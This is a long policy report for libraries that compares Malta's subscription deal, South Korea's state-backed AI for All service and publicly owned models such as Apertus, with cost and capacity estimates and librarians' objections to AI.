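A county library can choose between AI suppliers, but it is a small customer to all of them. A national government is a much bigger customer, and it can also pay companies to create a new service. Malta has bought its people subscriptions to ChatGPT. South Korea is paying Korean companies to run AI services on Korean models, with a launch set for 15 December 2026. Malta's approach gives people a stronger product sooner, while South Korea's costs far less per user and keeps more of the money and data in the country. But South Korea's approach works only if people who already have ChatGPT on their phones want to use something else.

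### Buying subscriptions

In May 2026 OpenAI and the Maltese government announced that every citizen who completes an AI literacy course can get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month. The University of Malta developed the course, which covers what AI can and can't do and how to use it responsibly, according to OpenAI (2026). The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) adds that residents registered with Malta's online identity system also qualify, as do citizens living abroad.

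The course teaches people who don't know how to start, and the subscription offers more to people who have outgrown the free plan. The subscription is worth $240, which may also persuade some people to take a course they would otherwise skip. But they have to use an online identity and complete the course before they get the subscription, and the people who find that hardest may be the ones who most need help. A library could help them with both steps.

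Neither Malta nor OpenAI has disclosed the price. The Next Web multiplies the list price by a population of about 540,000 to reach roughly $130 million. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* counts 574,000 eligible residents, which would raise the total to $138 million. The real bill is surely much lower, because OpenAI has reason to offer a discount and many people won't take the course. If one in five residents finished it, their subscriptions would cost about $28 million at list price. The payment terms matter as much as the discount. If Malta pays for each subscription, it pays the same for someone who opens ChatGPT once as for someone who uses it every day. If it pays a flat fee, low uptake raises the cost per user. Some of the money comes from a €100 million fund that the finance minister set aside for digital technology and AI for one year. The first free subscriptions run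 out in mid-2027.

Malta will be able to count how many people finish the course, as Emerging Europe points out. It would learn more by asking a sample of them six months later whether they still use ChatGPT, what they use it for, and whether they check its answers.

Estonia started with schools. Its AI Leap programme brought ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, to 20,000 secondary-school students from September 2025. Emerging Europe reports that Kristina Kallas, the education minister, opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each company knew that Estonia had an alternative. All 20,000 students have access, but they may not use it much. Californian schools gained internet connections but their test scores did not rise, so Estonia should check what students can do without the chatbot. Regular exams make that easier than measuring the effect on Maltese adults.

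Some reports say that the United Arab Emirates gives everyone free ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI's announcement of the Maltese scheme is evidence against them, because the company described that scheme as a "world's first". OpenAI would know if it had already made such a deal with a larger country, and would have little reason to hide it. The announcement doesn't rule out a more limited arrangement in the Emirates, or a later one.

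### South Korea's AI for All

On 13 July 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT promised an AI service that anyone in the country could use for free and without usage limits. The programme aims to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the digital divide, according to Koh (2026) in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*. Foreign companies can raise their prices or withdraw a service whenever they like. President Lee Jae-myung also wants to keep national data from leaking abroad. His policy chief has called AI access a basic right, as Bahk (2026) reported in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*.

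The companies must provide a general chatbot and an agent that finds public services, checks whether the user qualifies and applies for them. The essential functions of both must be free and unlimited, but companies may charge for specialised or advanced features, or fund them with advertising. *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026) reports that at least 50% of a service must run on Korean models that meet the government's test of independence, and at least 30% on Korean models from other companies. Companies may use foreign models only for things Korean ones can't do well, such as very hard reasoning. *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026) treats the 30% as additional to the 50%, which would leave at most 20% for anything else. If the two shares can overlap, the limit on foreign models is much looser. The companies own most of these models, unlike publicly developed ones such as Switzerland's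 Apertus.

In August the ministry chose three groups of companies from six applicants. Nam (2026) lists their members and models in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, and 김 (2026) names the services in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*.

| Lead company | Service | Main ways to reach it | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Eidot All | Phone calls and text messages | Its own A.X K2, with others from Upstage, Motif Technologies and LG |
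| Kakao | Toktok Baksa | The KakaoTalk messenger | Its own Kanana, with LG's EXAONE models |
| KT | Ieum Cube | Web search and television | Its own Mi:dm, with others from Upstage and Motif Technologies |

Phone calls and texts could reach people libraries miss, including those who are housebound or struggle with apps. They suit short questions best. A tenant who phones about an eviction notice has to read it aloud and can't easily go back over a long answer. KakaoTalk is more convenient for documents, and Kakao's chief executive says 49 million people use it, which is nearly the whole population.

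Access to government systems most clearly sets the programme apart from foreign chatbots. ChatGPT can explain how to get a certificate, but a Korean service could issue it. The ministries plan 46 public AI services, 31 of them this year, for purposes such as tax advice and patent searches.

A trial service was due to begin in September, but 유 (2026), in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*, reported that a closed trial began on 16 October. At the start of December the companies were still testing, and the ministry had a team attacking the services to find weaknesses. On 2 December the ministry confirmed that the services would launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, expects to add more functions after the launch and finish the services in 2027.

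### How many people the chips can serve

The government is letting the three groups use 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026 and plans to rent about 2,000 in 2027. Each group wants 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026, or 15 million altogether, according to Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026). That is about 29,000 monthly users per chip with 512 chips and 7,500 with 2,000. Some people will probably try more than one service, so the 15 million would count them more than once.

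Only a few of the monthly users will be waiting for an answer at any moment. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, cites an Nvidia benchmark in which one B200 chip produces about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model of 70 billion parameters (weights). If each user receives 50 tokens a second, a chip can answer 200 people at once. At that rate, the service could answer one in every 146 monthly users at the same time at launch, and one in 38 in 2027.

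When more people use the service at once, the companies could generate answers more slowly. At 10 tokens a second, text would still appear faster than most people read. But the model has to finish its hidden reasoning before the answer begins. If that reasoning takes 1,600 tokens, slowing from 50 tokens a second to 10 would lengthen the wait from 32 seconds to 160, and someone using the service by phone would probably hang up before the answer began.

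The number of people the chips can serve in a day is roughly:

(chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400) ÷ (tokens per user per day × peak factor)

Nam assumes that each user gets four 500-token answers a day and that demand at the busiest time is six times the average. Under these assumptions, 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day.

The table applies the same formula to both sets of chips. The long session is our tenant's ten questions about an eviction notice. Answering them took 20,000 output tokens, ten times Nam's daily allowance. We assume the larger model produces a fifth as many tokens per second.

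| Model | Use per person per day | 512 chips | 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Four short answers | 36.9 million people | 144 million |
| Medium | One long session | 3.7 million | 14.4 million |
| Larger | Four short answers | 7.4 million | 28.8 million |
| Larger | One long session | 0.7 million | 2.9 million |

These figures leave out the work of reading what users send, so a service whose users upload many leases would manage less.

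The ministry estimates that 2,000 chips can serve about 10 million people a day, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. That is 5,000 people per chip, compared with 72,000 on Nam's assumptions, so the ministry has probably allowed for larger models or longer answers. At the ministry's rate, the 512 launch chips could serve only 2.6 million people a day, about one in six of the intended monthly users. If one in three used the service each day, the companies would need about 1,000 chips. They may well have some chips of their own, since the programme requires them to invest alongside the government.

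A company that runs short of computing capacity can't limit basic questions without breaking the programme's rules, but it could send more of them to a smaller model. SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the one in the benchmark. It needn't be ten times slower, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the company will still have a strong incentive to use a smaller model at busy times. KT's group plans to use software that picks a model to suit each request. This is sensible if it sends questions about recipes to a small model and questions about eviction notices to a large one. The companies could also classify long documents as an advanced feature and charge for them. Users may therefore get unlimited basic questions with no guarantee of the quality of the answers.

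### What the money covers

Han and Shin (2026) report in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* that the government's 2027 budget proposal allocates 250 billion won to AI for All: about 170 billion to rent chips, 30 billion split equally among the three groups, and 50 billion to connect more agents. With 15 million users, that is about 16,700 won per user. At 1,400 to 1,500 won to the dollar, this equals $11 or $12 a year, about a twentieth of the list price of ChatGPT Plus. Buying Plus for 15 million people at list price would cost $3.6 billion a year.

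The comparison understates the cost of South Korea's programme, because the 250 billion won pays mainly for running models that already exist. The same ministry's budget includes 5.6 trillion won, 22 times as much, for developing top-level models and technology. Those models will have other uses, so not all of that cost belongs to AI for All, but a country without such models couldn't copy the programme for $12 a head. The $12 figure also omits what the companies spend and assumes the programme reaches its target number of users. With 3 million users, the same budget would come to 83,000 won each.

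Before the budget appeared, an official at an AI company told Nam that it was unclear how the operators would pay for tokens and stay solvent. The ministry later replied that 250 billion won was sufficient. That is plausible for 10 million daily users in 2027, but the companies hope to grow well beyond their first targets. SK Telecom wants 10 million monthly users next year, KT is preparing for up to 20 million, and Kakao aims for 30 million by 2030. Agents will also use more tokens than a chatbot because they take many steps to complete one application. Advertising and paid features could cover some of the cost, but both would make the service more like the commercial ones it is supposed to improve on.

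Funding for AI for All looks fairly secure for next year. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, gives the AI budget as 9.4 trillion won after a parliamentary session on 2 December. The September proposal had the same total, so the programme's share was probably kept.

Part of the programme's purpose is to find customers for Korean AI companies. Pranab Baruah, a technology policy expert whom Han quotes, calls it "essentially an industrial policy". This explains the interest in Korean chips and the rules on domestic models, which would be hard to justify if the only aim were to give poorer people the best AI available. FuriosaAI, a chip company in Kakao's group, wants domestic chips to produce 70% to 80% of the programme's tokens. Until then, the domestic chatbot that replaces a foreign one will still run on American chips.

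### Quality, Naver and mistakes

Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the developers had first aimed to match foreign companies' free services but now reached at least 90% of the performance of paid ones, according to 김's *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (2026). A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), gives the figure as almost 90% of the performance of some foreign companies' paid services. Neither report includes the test behind the figure, and the figure's meaning depends heavily on that test. For example, if a paid model answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, a model that scored 90% as high would answer about 86 correctly and make 14 mistakes instead of 5.

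Kim Se-woong, a vice-president at Kakao, one of the companies, said in September that Korean AI might not be able to beat American companies' tools on performance alone for now. According to *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까* (안, 2026), he wants to compete on convenience. That is a reasonable plan for serving people who need a certificate or a booking, but it is less helpful to a tenant with an eviction notice, who mostly wants good advice.

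The ministry has said that it cares more about how well the service works for users than about benchmark scores, and that people won't use a poor service. People probably will abandon a service that is slow or confusing, but they often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The ministry could therefore have experts mark a few hundred answers from each service and from its foreign rivals, and publish the results.

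Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, isn't taking part in AI for All. Nam reports that it considered joining but chose to focus on its existing AI business. It was reportedly worried about the schedule and about having to use other companies' models, which would reduce its return on the investment. Naver had also lost its place in the government's national model project in January because of doubts about its model's independence. Without Naver, the programme lacks an obvious way to reach people, though KakaoTalk makes up for much of that. The more awkward problem is that Naver already offers free AI services, so the programme has a domestic competitor as well as foreign ones.

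AI for All also overlaps with other government projects. The interior ministry already runs an AI assistant for public services with Naver and Kakao. *개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복* (서, 2026) reports that parliament's budget office listed that assistant, AI for All and a planned AI platform for civil petitions as similar projects. Someone looking for a government benefit doesn't need three assistants, especially if each requires a separate account.

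In October an opposition lawmaker, Kim Jang-gyeom, asked who would pay compensation if the AI misled an elderly person about claiming a basic pension. Several companies and models contribute to each service, and the government's name on it may lead people to expect the state to pay. Bae answered that each service has an operator and promised to clarify each company's share of responsibility (서 and 안, 2026, *모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나*). The ministry has since said it will discuss writing the companies' duties to investigate and compensate into the terms of service, and it is considering letting users obtain the records they would need to prove their case (서, 2026, *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*).

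### The data dividend

Two weeks before the launch of AI for All, Bae told the cabinet that the programme's main advantage was a nearly paid-quality service for free. President Lee replied that free wasn't desirable. He argued that people place little value on free things and that companies with guaranteed support have no reason to work hard, as 최 (2026) reports in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. He wanted a way to charge that didn't burden anyone, even if people got all their money back.

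Lee asked the ministry to consider several ways to do this. The government could give people coupons to spend on the AI service they prefer, so that companies earn more by attracting users. It could pay a "data dividend" to people who share records of how they use AI, since those records help improve Korean models. It could also give people who study with the service points to exchange for vouchers they can spend locally. Bae suggested giving points for shared data. These are proposals, and the July rules still require the essential functions to be free.

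Coupons are the best of these ideas. They would keep the service free to the user while giving companies a reason to improve it, and someone who dislikes one service could take the coupon to another. A refundable fee would be worse for poor people, who would have to find the money first and then claim it back, and who would be hurt most if they forgot to claim.

Lee wants a data dividend to pay more to people who use the service more, because they produce more data. In most countries that have figures, heavy users of AI tend to be younger and better educated, so much of the money would go to people who need it least. Poorer people would have the strongest reason to share conversations about debts or illnesses that they would rather keep private. Paying people to use the service would also attract people, or programs, that submit meaningless questions to collect points, and records of those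 questions would have little value for training.

The South Korean government plans to reward companies for heavy use, probably by giving more chips from March 2027 to the groups with more subscribers and active users. That is a sensible way to send computing power where people need it, but it also gives companies a reason to prolong conversations. A service that settles a pension question in one answer would look less active than one that takes six. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), from the Korea Economic Institute of America, argues that a government can provide access simply by deciding to, but that the capacity to evaluate AI's effects on areas such as public services still has to be built. The government could start by counting how many people successfully claimed a benefit they had been missing, and comparing that with claims made in the ordinary way.

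## Publicly run computing and publicly owned models

South Korea's government rents the chips for AI for All, but companies own most of the models and run the services. Some researchers and advocates want the public to own more of the system. They propose a public option for AI, a service open to anyone that a government or other public body provides or guarantees alongside commercial ones. Parts of such a service already exist, but most of the public money so far has gone into supercomputers for researchers. Libraries need someone to keep a model running all day to answer patrons, and few public bodies do that.

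### The layers of a public option

The bottom layer is chips and the data centres that house them. Developers use these to train a model, which is the second layer. The third is inference, which means running the model to answer people's questions, and it needs its own chips for as long as people keep asking. The top layer is the interface, which includes the page where a person types and the accounts, system prompt and safety filters behind it.

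Each layer can be public or private. Weber County owns the machines and the interface for BrAIny but didn't train the models. A library that puts its own page in front of a commercial model controls only the interface.

To offer AI access, a library needs a suitable interface and dependable inference. It doesn't need to own a data centre or train a model, just as it doesn't need to own a printing press to lend books. It still has reason to care who owns the model, because the owner decides whether there will be a next version and what it will be like.

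Public bodies have neglected inference more than any other layer. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) points out that national supercomputing centres aren't set up to serve the public around the clock. They mostly run jobs from a queue, which suits researchers who can wait days for results but not a tenant who needs prompt help with an eviction notice. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, observes that the public institutions that publish models don't run inference services for them because that isn't their mission. AWS has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, since it sells the computing that fills it.

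### Computing for researchers

The table shows the main public computing projects. The figures for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) come from *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), and those for Empire AI come from *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2026). *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (StateScoop, 2026) describes CalCompute.

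| Project | Money | Users | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | $35 million over five years for its operations centre | About 900 teams of researchers and educators since 2024 | Moving from pilot to lasting programme |
| Empire AI, New York | Over $500 million, public and private | Researchers at ten universities and institutes | Second machine running, permanent centre due by the end of 2027 |
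| CalCompute, California | Left out of the state budget | None yet | Report due by 1 January 2027 |
| AI factories, European Union | Part of about €7 billion for public supercomputing in 2021–2027 | Researchers and companies | Operating and expanding |

NAIRR mainly shares other organisations' computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and counts more than 25 private partners, which according to GovExec (2026) include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The $35 million pays for a web portal, training and user support. NSF now treats the programme as permanent, but MeriTalk reports that senators had to reintroduce a bill this year to establish it in law. Without such a law, NAIRR depends on NSF choosing to continue its funding.

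New York has spent more on its own computers. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and had more than 300 research projects waiting when it opened fully in August. Empire AI said in an earlier release that the permanent centre was on schedule for 2026, so it is now about a year late.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) ordered a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that has not yet been built, but the order takes effect only once the state funds it. After the state left CalCompute out of its budget, an independent group formed the planning consortium with the responsible agency's approval. That agency recommended in November that the state fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent safety verifiers. Unlike planners of the other American projects, CalCompute's planners are also considering nonprofits and community organisations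 that can't afford commercial AI, which could include libraries.

The European Union's AI factories are centres attached to public supercomputers, where researchers and companies, especially small ones, can train and test models. OpenEuroLLM, a large European project, has more than 10 million hours of chip time on four such supercomputers to train open models.

California's community colleges want an AI network that is closer to what a library needs. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that they want $21 million from the state next year for the network, which would depend less on outside companies and, they say, cost a fraction of the commercial price. The University of California is considering a similar project, but in November it announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. Even a university system with a supercomputer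 centre evidently finds it easier to buy a subscription than to build a substitute.

### Apertus

The best-known publicly owned model is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained it on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano (CSCS, 2026). It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2026), the research paper on the first version, reports training on 15 trillion tokens in about 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English.

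Apertus's developers publish its training data and code as well as its weights, so outsiders can check what the model learned from. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* cites OLMo, a similarly open series from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute is a private nonprofit that relies on Google and Nvidia for computing, so OLMo is not under public control. Public control hardly matters to a library using the current version of Apertus, because the licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. It matters more for future versions, because Swiss voters have some say in whether there will be another Apertus, while library patrons in Utah have none.

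Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can read images and reason before it answers. It can take in 262,144 tokens at once (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026), which is more than thirty times the length of our tenant's notice and lease. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by Swissinfo, reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times within a year. One person can download a model many times and never use it, so the 70 or more outside deployments known to the Apertus team are better evidence of use. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages. Many library patrons also need help with official letters in a language they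 read poorly.

Apertus has lacked feedback from ordinary users, which commercial developers collect through their own chatbots. In September, the Apertus team agreed with the Swiss company Proton to receive feedback that users of Proton's assistant Lumo choose to share, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Libraries could offer patrons the same choice, though many patrons' questions are too personal to pass on.

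### From a library terminal to Apertus

The Public AI Inference Utility, which some library pilots may use, supplies the inference that the Swiss universities don't. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes how its engineers built the service for the launch of Apertus in 2025. A question from a library computer travels roughly as follows:

1. The patron opens the chat page in a browser. The smaller model no longer requires a login, so someone without an email address can use it. A library can also build its own page and send questions to the Utility's programming interface, which uses the same format as OpenAI's.
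2. The chat software adds a system prompt and, if the patron wants, results from a web search. Public AI has national prompts for Switzerland and Singapore. An American library would do better to write its own and use the programming interface.
3. A routing program checks that the user hasn't exceeded a limit, and filters look for personal information, abuse and attempts to override the model's instructions.
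4. Another program sends the question to a group of computers with room for it. At launch these included machines in Zurich, in Austria and at a German research centre.
5. Those computers run the question through Apertus together with other people's questions, which uses the chips more efficiently, and send the answer back to the library as the model generates it.

The filter for personal information could cause trouble with an eviction notice, which consists largely of names, addresses and dates. The tenant loses nothing if the filter hides the landlord's name, but may not understand what happened if it blocks the whole message. A librarian should therefore try a sample notice before recommending the service.

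The programming interface was free in September 2025, with a limit of 20 requests a minute, according to a comment beneath the announcement from Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts open models. That limit would allow 40 patrons to use it at once if each asked a question every two minutes. One free account could therefore have served Weber County's estimated five users at a time, but an introductory offer is a poor basis for a permanent library service.

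### What public inference costs

For Apertus's first month, the Utility had more than 115,000 hours of donated chip time across 20 clusters, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland*. That equals about 160 chips running day and night. Public AI also relies on advertising subsidies and is considering paid plans. It hopes governments and institutions will eventually provide steady funding.

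Its Zurich machines show roughly what that funding would buy. Amazon provided about $124,000 in credits for three months' use of 24 chips, which Public AI aimed to use to serve 2,500 people at once. The computing cost about $57 an hour, or 2.3 cents per person per hour with 2,500 users. With only Weber County's five users, the same machines would cost more than $11 per person per hour. A public inference service therefore makes sense for a state or country but very little sense for a single county.

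We can estimate the national cost from the 357 million computer sessions that American libraries hosted in 2007. If libraries open 60 hours a week and one session in ten includes an hour with the AI, about 11,400 people would be using it at any moment during opening hours. Serving them would take nearly five installations like Zurich's and cost about $2.3 million a year, or 6 cents per AI session. Tripling the capacity to handle busy hours would raise the cost to about $7 million a year, about what NAIRR's operations centre receives annually.

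The true cost could be several times higher. The 2,500 users were a target that Public AI set by looking at the launch of a Meta model, and other partners handled much of the traffic. Use from home and the engineers' salaries would also raise the cost. Even $30 million would be about a quarter of 1% of what local governments spend on libraries.

Public inference is affordable but not the cheapest choice. The same number of long sessions would cost about $730,000 at the GPT-6 Luna prices used earlier. A government that chooses public inference pays extra for independence and openness, and needs to decide how much those are worth.

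### The case for public AI

*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing a model's weights is not enough, though advocates of open models often assume it is. Anyone with an ordinary computer can run, change and share most open-source software, but a large AI model needs a great deal of computing just to answer questions, and improving it requires feedback that companies keep to themselves. The paper compares this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so vast that only people who can pay for a private guide can find them.

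The paper proposes that governments fund inference and later improvements as well as the original training, and that everyone be able to use and adapt competitive models. It also proposes that institutions that answer to the public host these models, and that private companies make commitments on openness and safety. Joshua Tan is the Utility's product lead, so the paper is partly an argument for funding the kind of service he runs.

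The paper's strongest evidence that public computing can make a difference is CLAP, an audio model that the nonprofit LAION trained with the help of public supercomputers. In January 2026 people were downloading CLAP 14 million times a month, compared with about 6 million for one of Meta's small Llama models and 170,000 for a comparable OLMo model. A nonprofit with enough computing can evidently match a company in popularity, at least with specialised models, which cost far less to train than a frontier chatbot.

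Tan and colleagues also worry that companies can withdraw what they now give away. Alibaba ended the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly turned towards closed models. This is a good reason not to depend on one company's next release, but a weaker reason to avoid open models altogether, because a library that has downloaded one under a permissive licence can keep running it whatever the company does. Companies can withdraw donated computing just as easily. The Utility's Amazon credits were due to last three months, and Intel then backed further machines, also in Amazon's cloud.

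Two proposals from 2024 reach similar conclusions with different arguments. In a paper published by Vanderbilt University, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue on national security grounds that a government that relies on a few AI contractors risks high prices and the loss of its own expertise. They want the government to build and run AI itself and regulate private providers somewhat like utilities. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, puts less weight on government ownership. It wants nonprofits, companies and volunteers to help build AI that serves the public and that people can freely use and shape. Under the Vanderbilt proposal, government agencies might be the only users, so library patrons could get nothing. Mozilla's version fits libraries better but leaves open who would pay the monthly computing bill.

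### Delay, control and crowding out

Governments are slow to build computing centres. New York's governor announced Empire AI in 2024, and its permanent centre is now due to open nearly four years after that. Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects have often gone badly, but cite successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, though Hubble launched years late with a misshapen mirror. Their suggestion that governments start with the money they already spend on AI is a better reply. In June, for instance, California negotiated half-price access to Claude for its agencies, and such contracts could also require terms that help the public. Governments can avoid much of the construction delay by renting computers, if they can sign the contract quickly.

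Politicians can withhold funding from a public service, as CalCompute's experience shows, and a government that owns a model may be tempted to influence its answers. A service with funders in several countries would be harder for any one government to control, but its funders would also find it harder to agree on who should fix outages.

Publicly run computing and models could crowd out other research and commercial suppliers. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing, which leaves less for other research, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges in Ibrahim's article that people dispute the allocation. A free public service could also take customers from small commercial hosts, including those that already rent out Apertus, and leave libraries with fewer suppliers. A government could reduce the second risk by giving libraries money for inference and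 letting them choose any public or private host.

Public projects can also compete with each other for computing. Tan and colleagues describe how European countries trained separate models for their own languages, which divided public computing among so many projects that none had enough to build a frontier model. Europeans are now putting more effort into shared multilingual models.

### The gap in ability

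Open-weight models as a group are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the gap depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, and about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

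Most libraries couldn't run the models behind those figures. A model's size in bytes is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model from July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory. At the same compression, the larger Apertus would need 35 gigabytes, which a good workstation could hold, and the smaller one would need 4, which a laptop could hold. A library that wants a nearly up-to-date open model would therefore usually have to use one hosted elsewhere.

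Apertus is further behind. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. That is one engineer's estimate, and version 1.5 has improved on the first version. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

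The most useful comparison for libraries comes from Liip, a digital agency that runs a chatbot answering questions about the city of Zurich. In August, Liip asked the same 20 questions of two versions of the chatbot, one using the larger Apertus 1.5 and the other using GPT-5.6 Luna, then one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Both versions searched the same city web pages. Software scored each answer from 1 to 6, and Liip counted scores above 3 as good. Liip also measured faithfulness, or how closely an answer matched the pages it drew on.

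| Measure | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 20 questions | 4.70 | 5.15 |
| Good answers, 20 questions | 75% | 95% |
| Faithfulness, 20 questions | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Good answers, real users | 59% | 87% |

A difference of four good answers out of 20 could be luck. The last row covers 287 answers from Apertus and 216 from Luna, so luck is an unlikely explanation there, but those users asked the two versions different questions. The software around the models also differed. Liip gave Apertus half as much source text per question, because its tokens cost about four times as much, and used a weaker search program to find that text. Apertus scored 6 when asked in German how old the city was, and 2 when asked in English. Liip attributes the gap to the search program, which was poor at matching English questions with German pages.

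Apertus also refused more often. When asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 had named the previous mayor, while version 1.5 answered that its sources didn't contain the name. Luna correctly named the current mayor. For a tenant asking about a notice period, a correct answer is best, but a refusal is much better than an outdated rule, because a tenant who gets no answer will ask somebody else.

The gap matters little for tasks where a patron can see whether the result is good or staff can check it, such as putting a letter into plainer words, drafting a CV or practising English. Apertus may be the better choice for some translation, since Artificialy often prefers it for the Swiss national languages. OCUL suggests similar uses in librarians' own work, such as writing catalogue records and analysing documents with the help of local models.

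The model's strength matters much more for programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks such as finding a benefit and applying for it. Apertus trails open models of similar size at programming and mathematics, and Artificialy finds it weaker as an agent. A small business owner who wants a working website, or a student stuck on calculus, should get a stronger model if the library can afford one.

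Legal and medical questions are the hardest to match to a model, because an ordinary request for an explanation can contain one detail that decides a case. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes with such details, but it can't use a rule that the search program failed to find. A library with a month of an engineer's time to spend on helping tenants should probably use it to supply the model with the current housing rules, whichever model it uses.

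## Choosing models and setting rules for what they may say

A library has to decide whether to offer a model at all before it compares Apertus with Luna, and many librarians would rather not offer one. Jane Friedman's *AI and Libraries* reports that about 34% of librarians surveyed by the Book Industry Study Group, an American trade association, said they were ethically opposed to using AI. Libraries that go ahead need a way to choose a model, since nobody can read one from cover to cover like a book. They also need rules for what the model may say, and outsiders will find a change in those rules much harder to notice than a missing book.

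### Reasons to refuse

The objection closest to a librarian's daily work is that chatbots can be inaccurate. In *Libraries and AI*, Cox gives anecdotal evidence that people now ask librarians for sources that a chatbot invented. A web page usually has an owner and often a date that a patron can check, while a chatbot's answer may have neither. Supporters can reply that libraries have offered internet access for decades, even though some pages are false. Given that difference, their argument supports using a chatbot to write a cover letter, which the patron can judge, but not to look up a notice period.

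Other librarians object that developers trained their models on copyrighted works without permission. The law won't settle this soon. カレントアウェアネス・ポータル's *国際図書館連盟（IFLA）、著作権と生成AIに関する法整備の現状に関する調査結果を発表* (2026) describes a survey by IFLA, the international federation of library associations, which received 26 replies from 23 countries. Some countries had amended their laws quickly, some were waiting and others had decided to do nothing. A library concerned about copyright could choose a model whose training data is published, such as Apertus. ALA's *Library AI Policy* suggests a stricter rule for staff, that AI tools should draw on the public domain and not on copyrighted sources, but hardly any general chatbot could meet it.

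The labour objection is partly that developers have relied on very low-paid people to label data and remove toxic content, and partly that library staff fear for their jobs. In its June 2026 guidance, ALA advises libraries not to buy tools whose vendors can't document ethical labour practices, and not to replace reference staff with chatbots. Weber County trained its staff to help people use BrAIny, so staff and chatbots can coexist. A council with a deficit might still see a chatbot as a cheap substitute for reference staff, so a library should get a commitment on staffing before it introduces one.

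Energy use is a weaker reason to refuse a text chatbot than a video generator. Cox thinks a single prompt probably has very little environmental impact unless it is used to generate video, and cites research suggesting that a person doing the same task might have a larger impact. Cox worries more about the mines and data centres that AI relies on, and about companies that disclose too little to measure the damage. A library that shares these worries could drop the video tool from a bundle and keep the chatbot.

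Surveillance especially troubles librarians in schools and universities. One librarian argues in C&RL News that constant monitoring through educational technology gets in the way of real relationships with students. This is a reason to refuse products that monitor students, but not to refuse a model that runs on the library's own machines.

At ALA's annual conference in June, Michael Hanegan, who founded a centre on the future of learning and work, argued against libraries refusing to engage with AI. According to American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026), Hanegan's mother often falls for deepfakes, and he asked which institution would help her if libraries ignored AI. Like other arguments based on AI literacy, this one supports offering classes more than buying a model. Brandy McNeil of the New York Public Library, who spoke on the same panel, said that what matters is giving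 patrons agency, not whether the library adopts AI.

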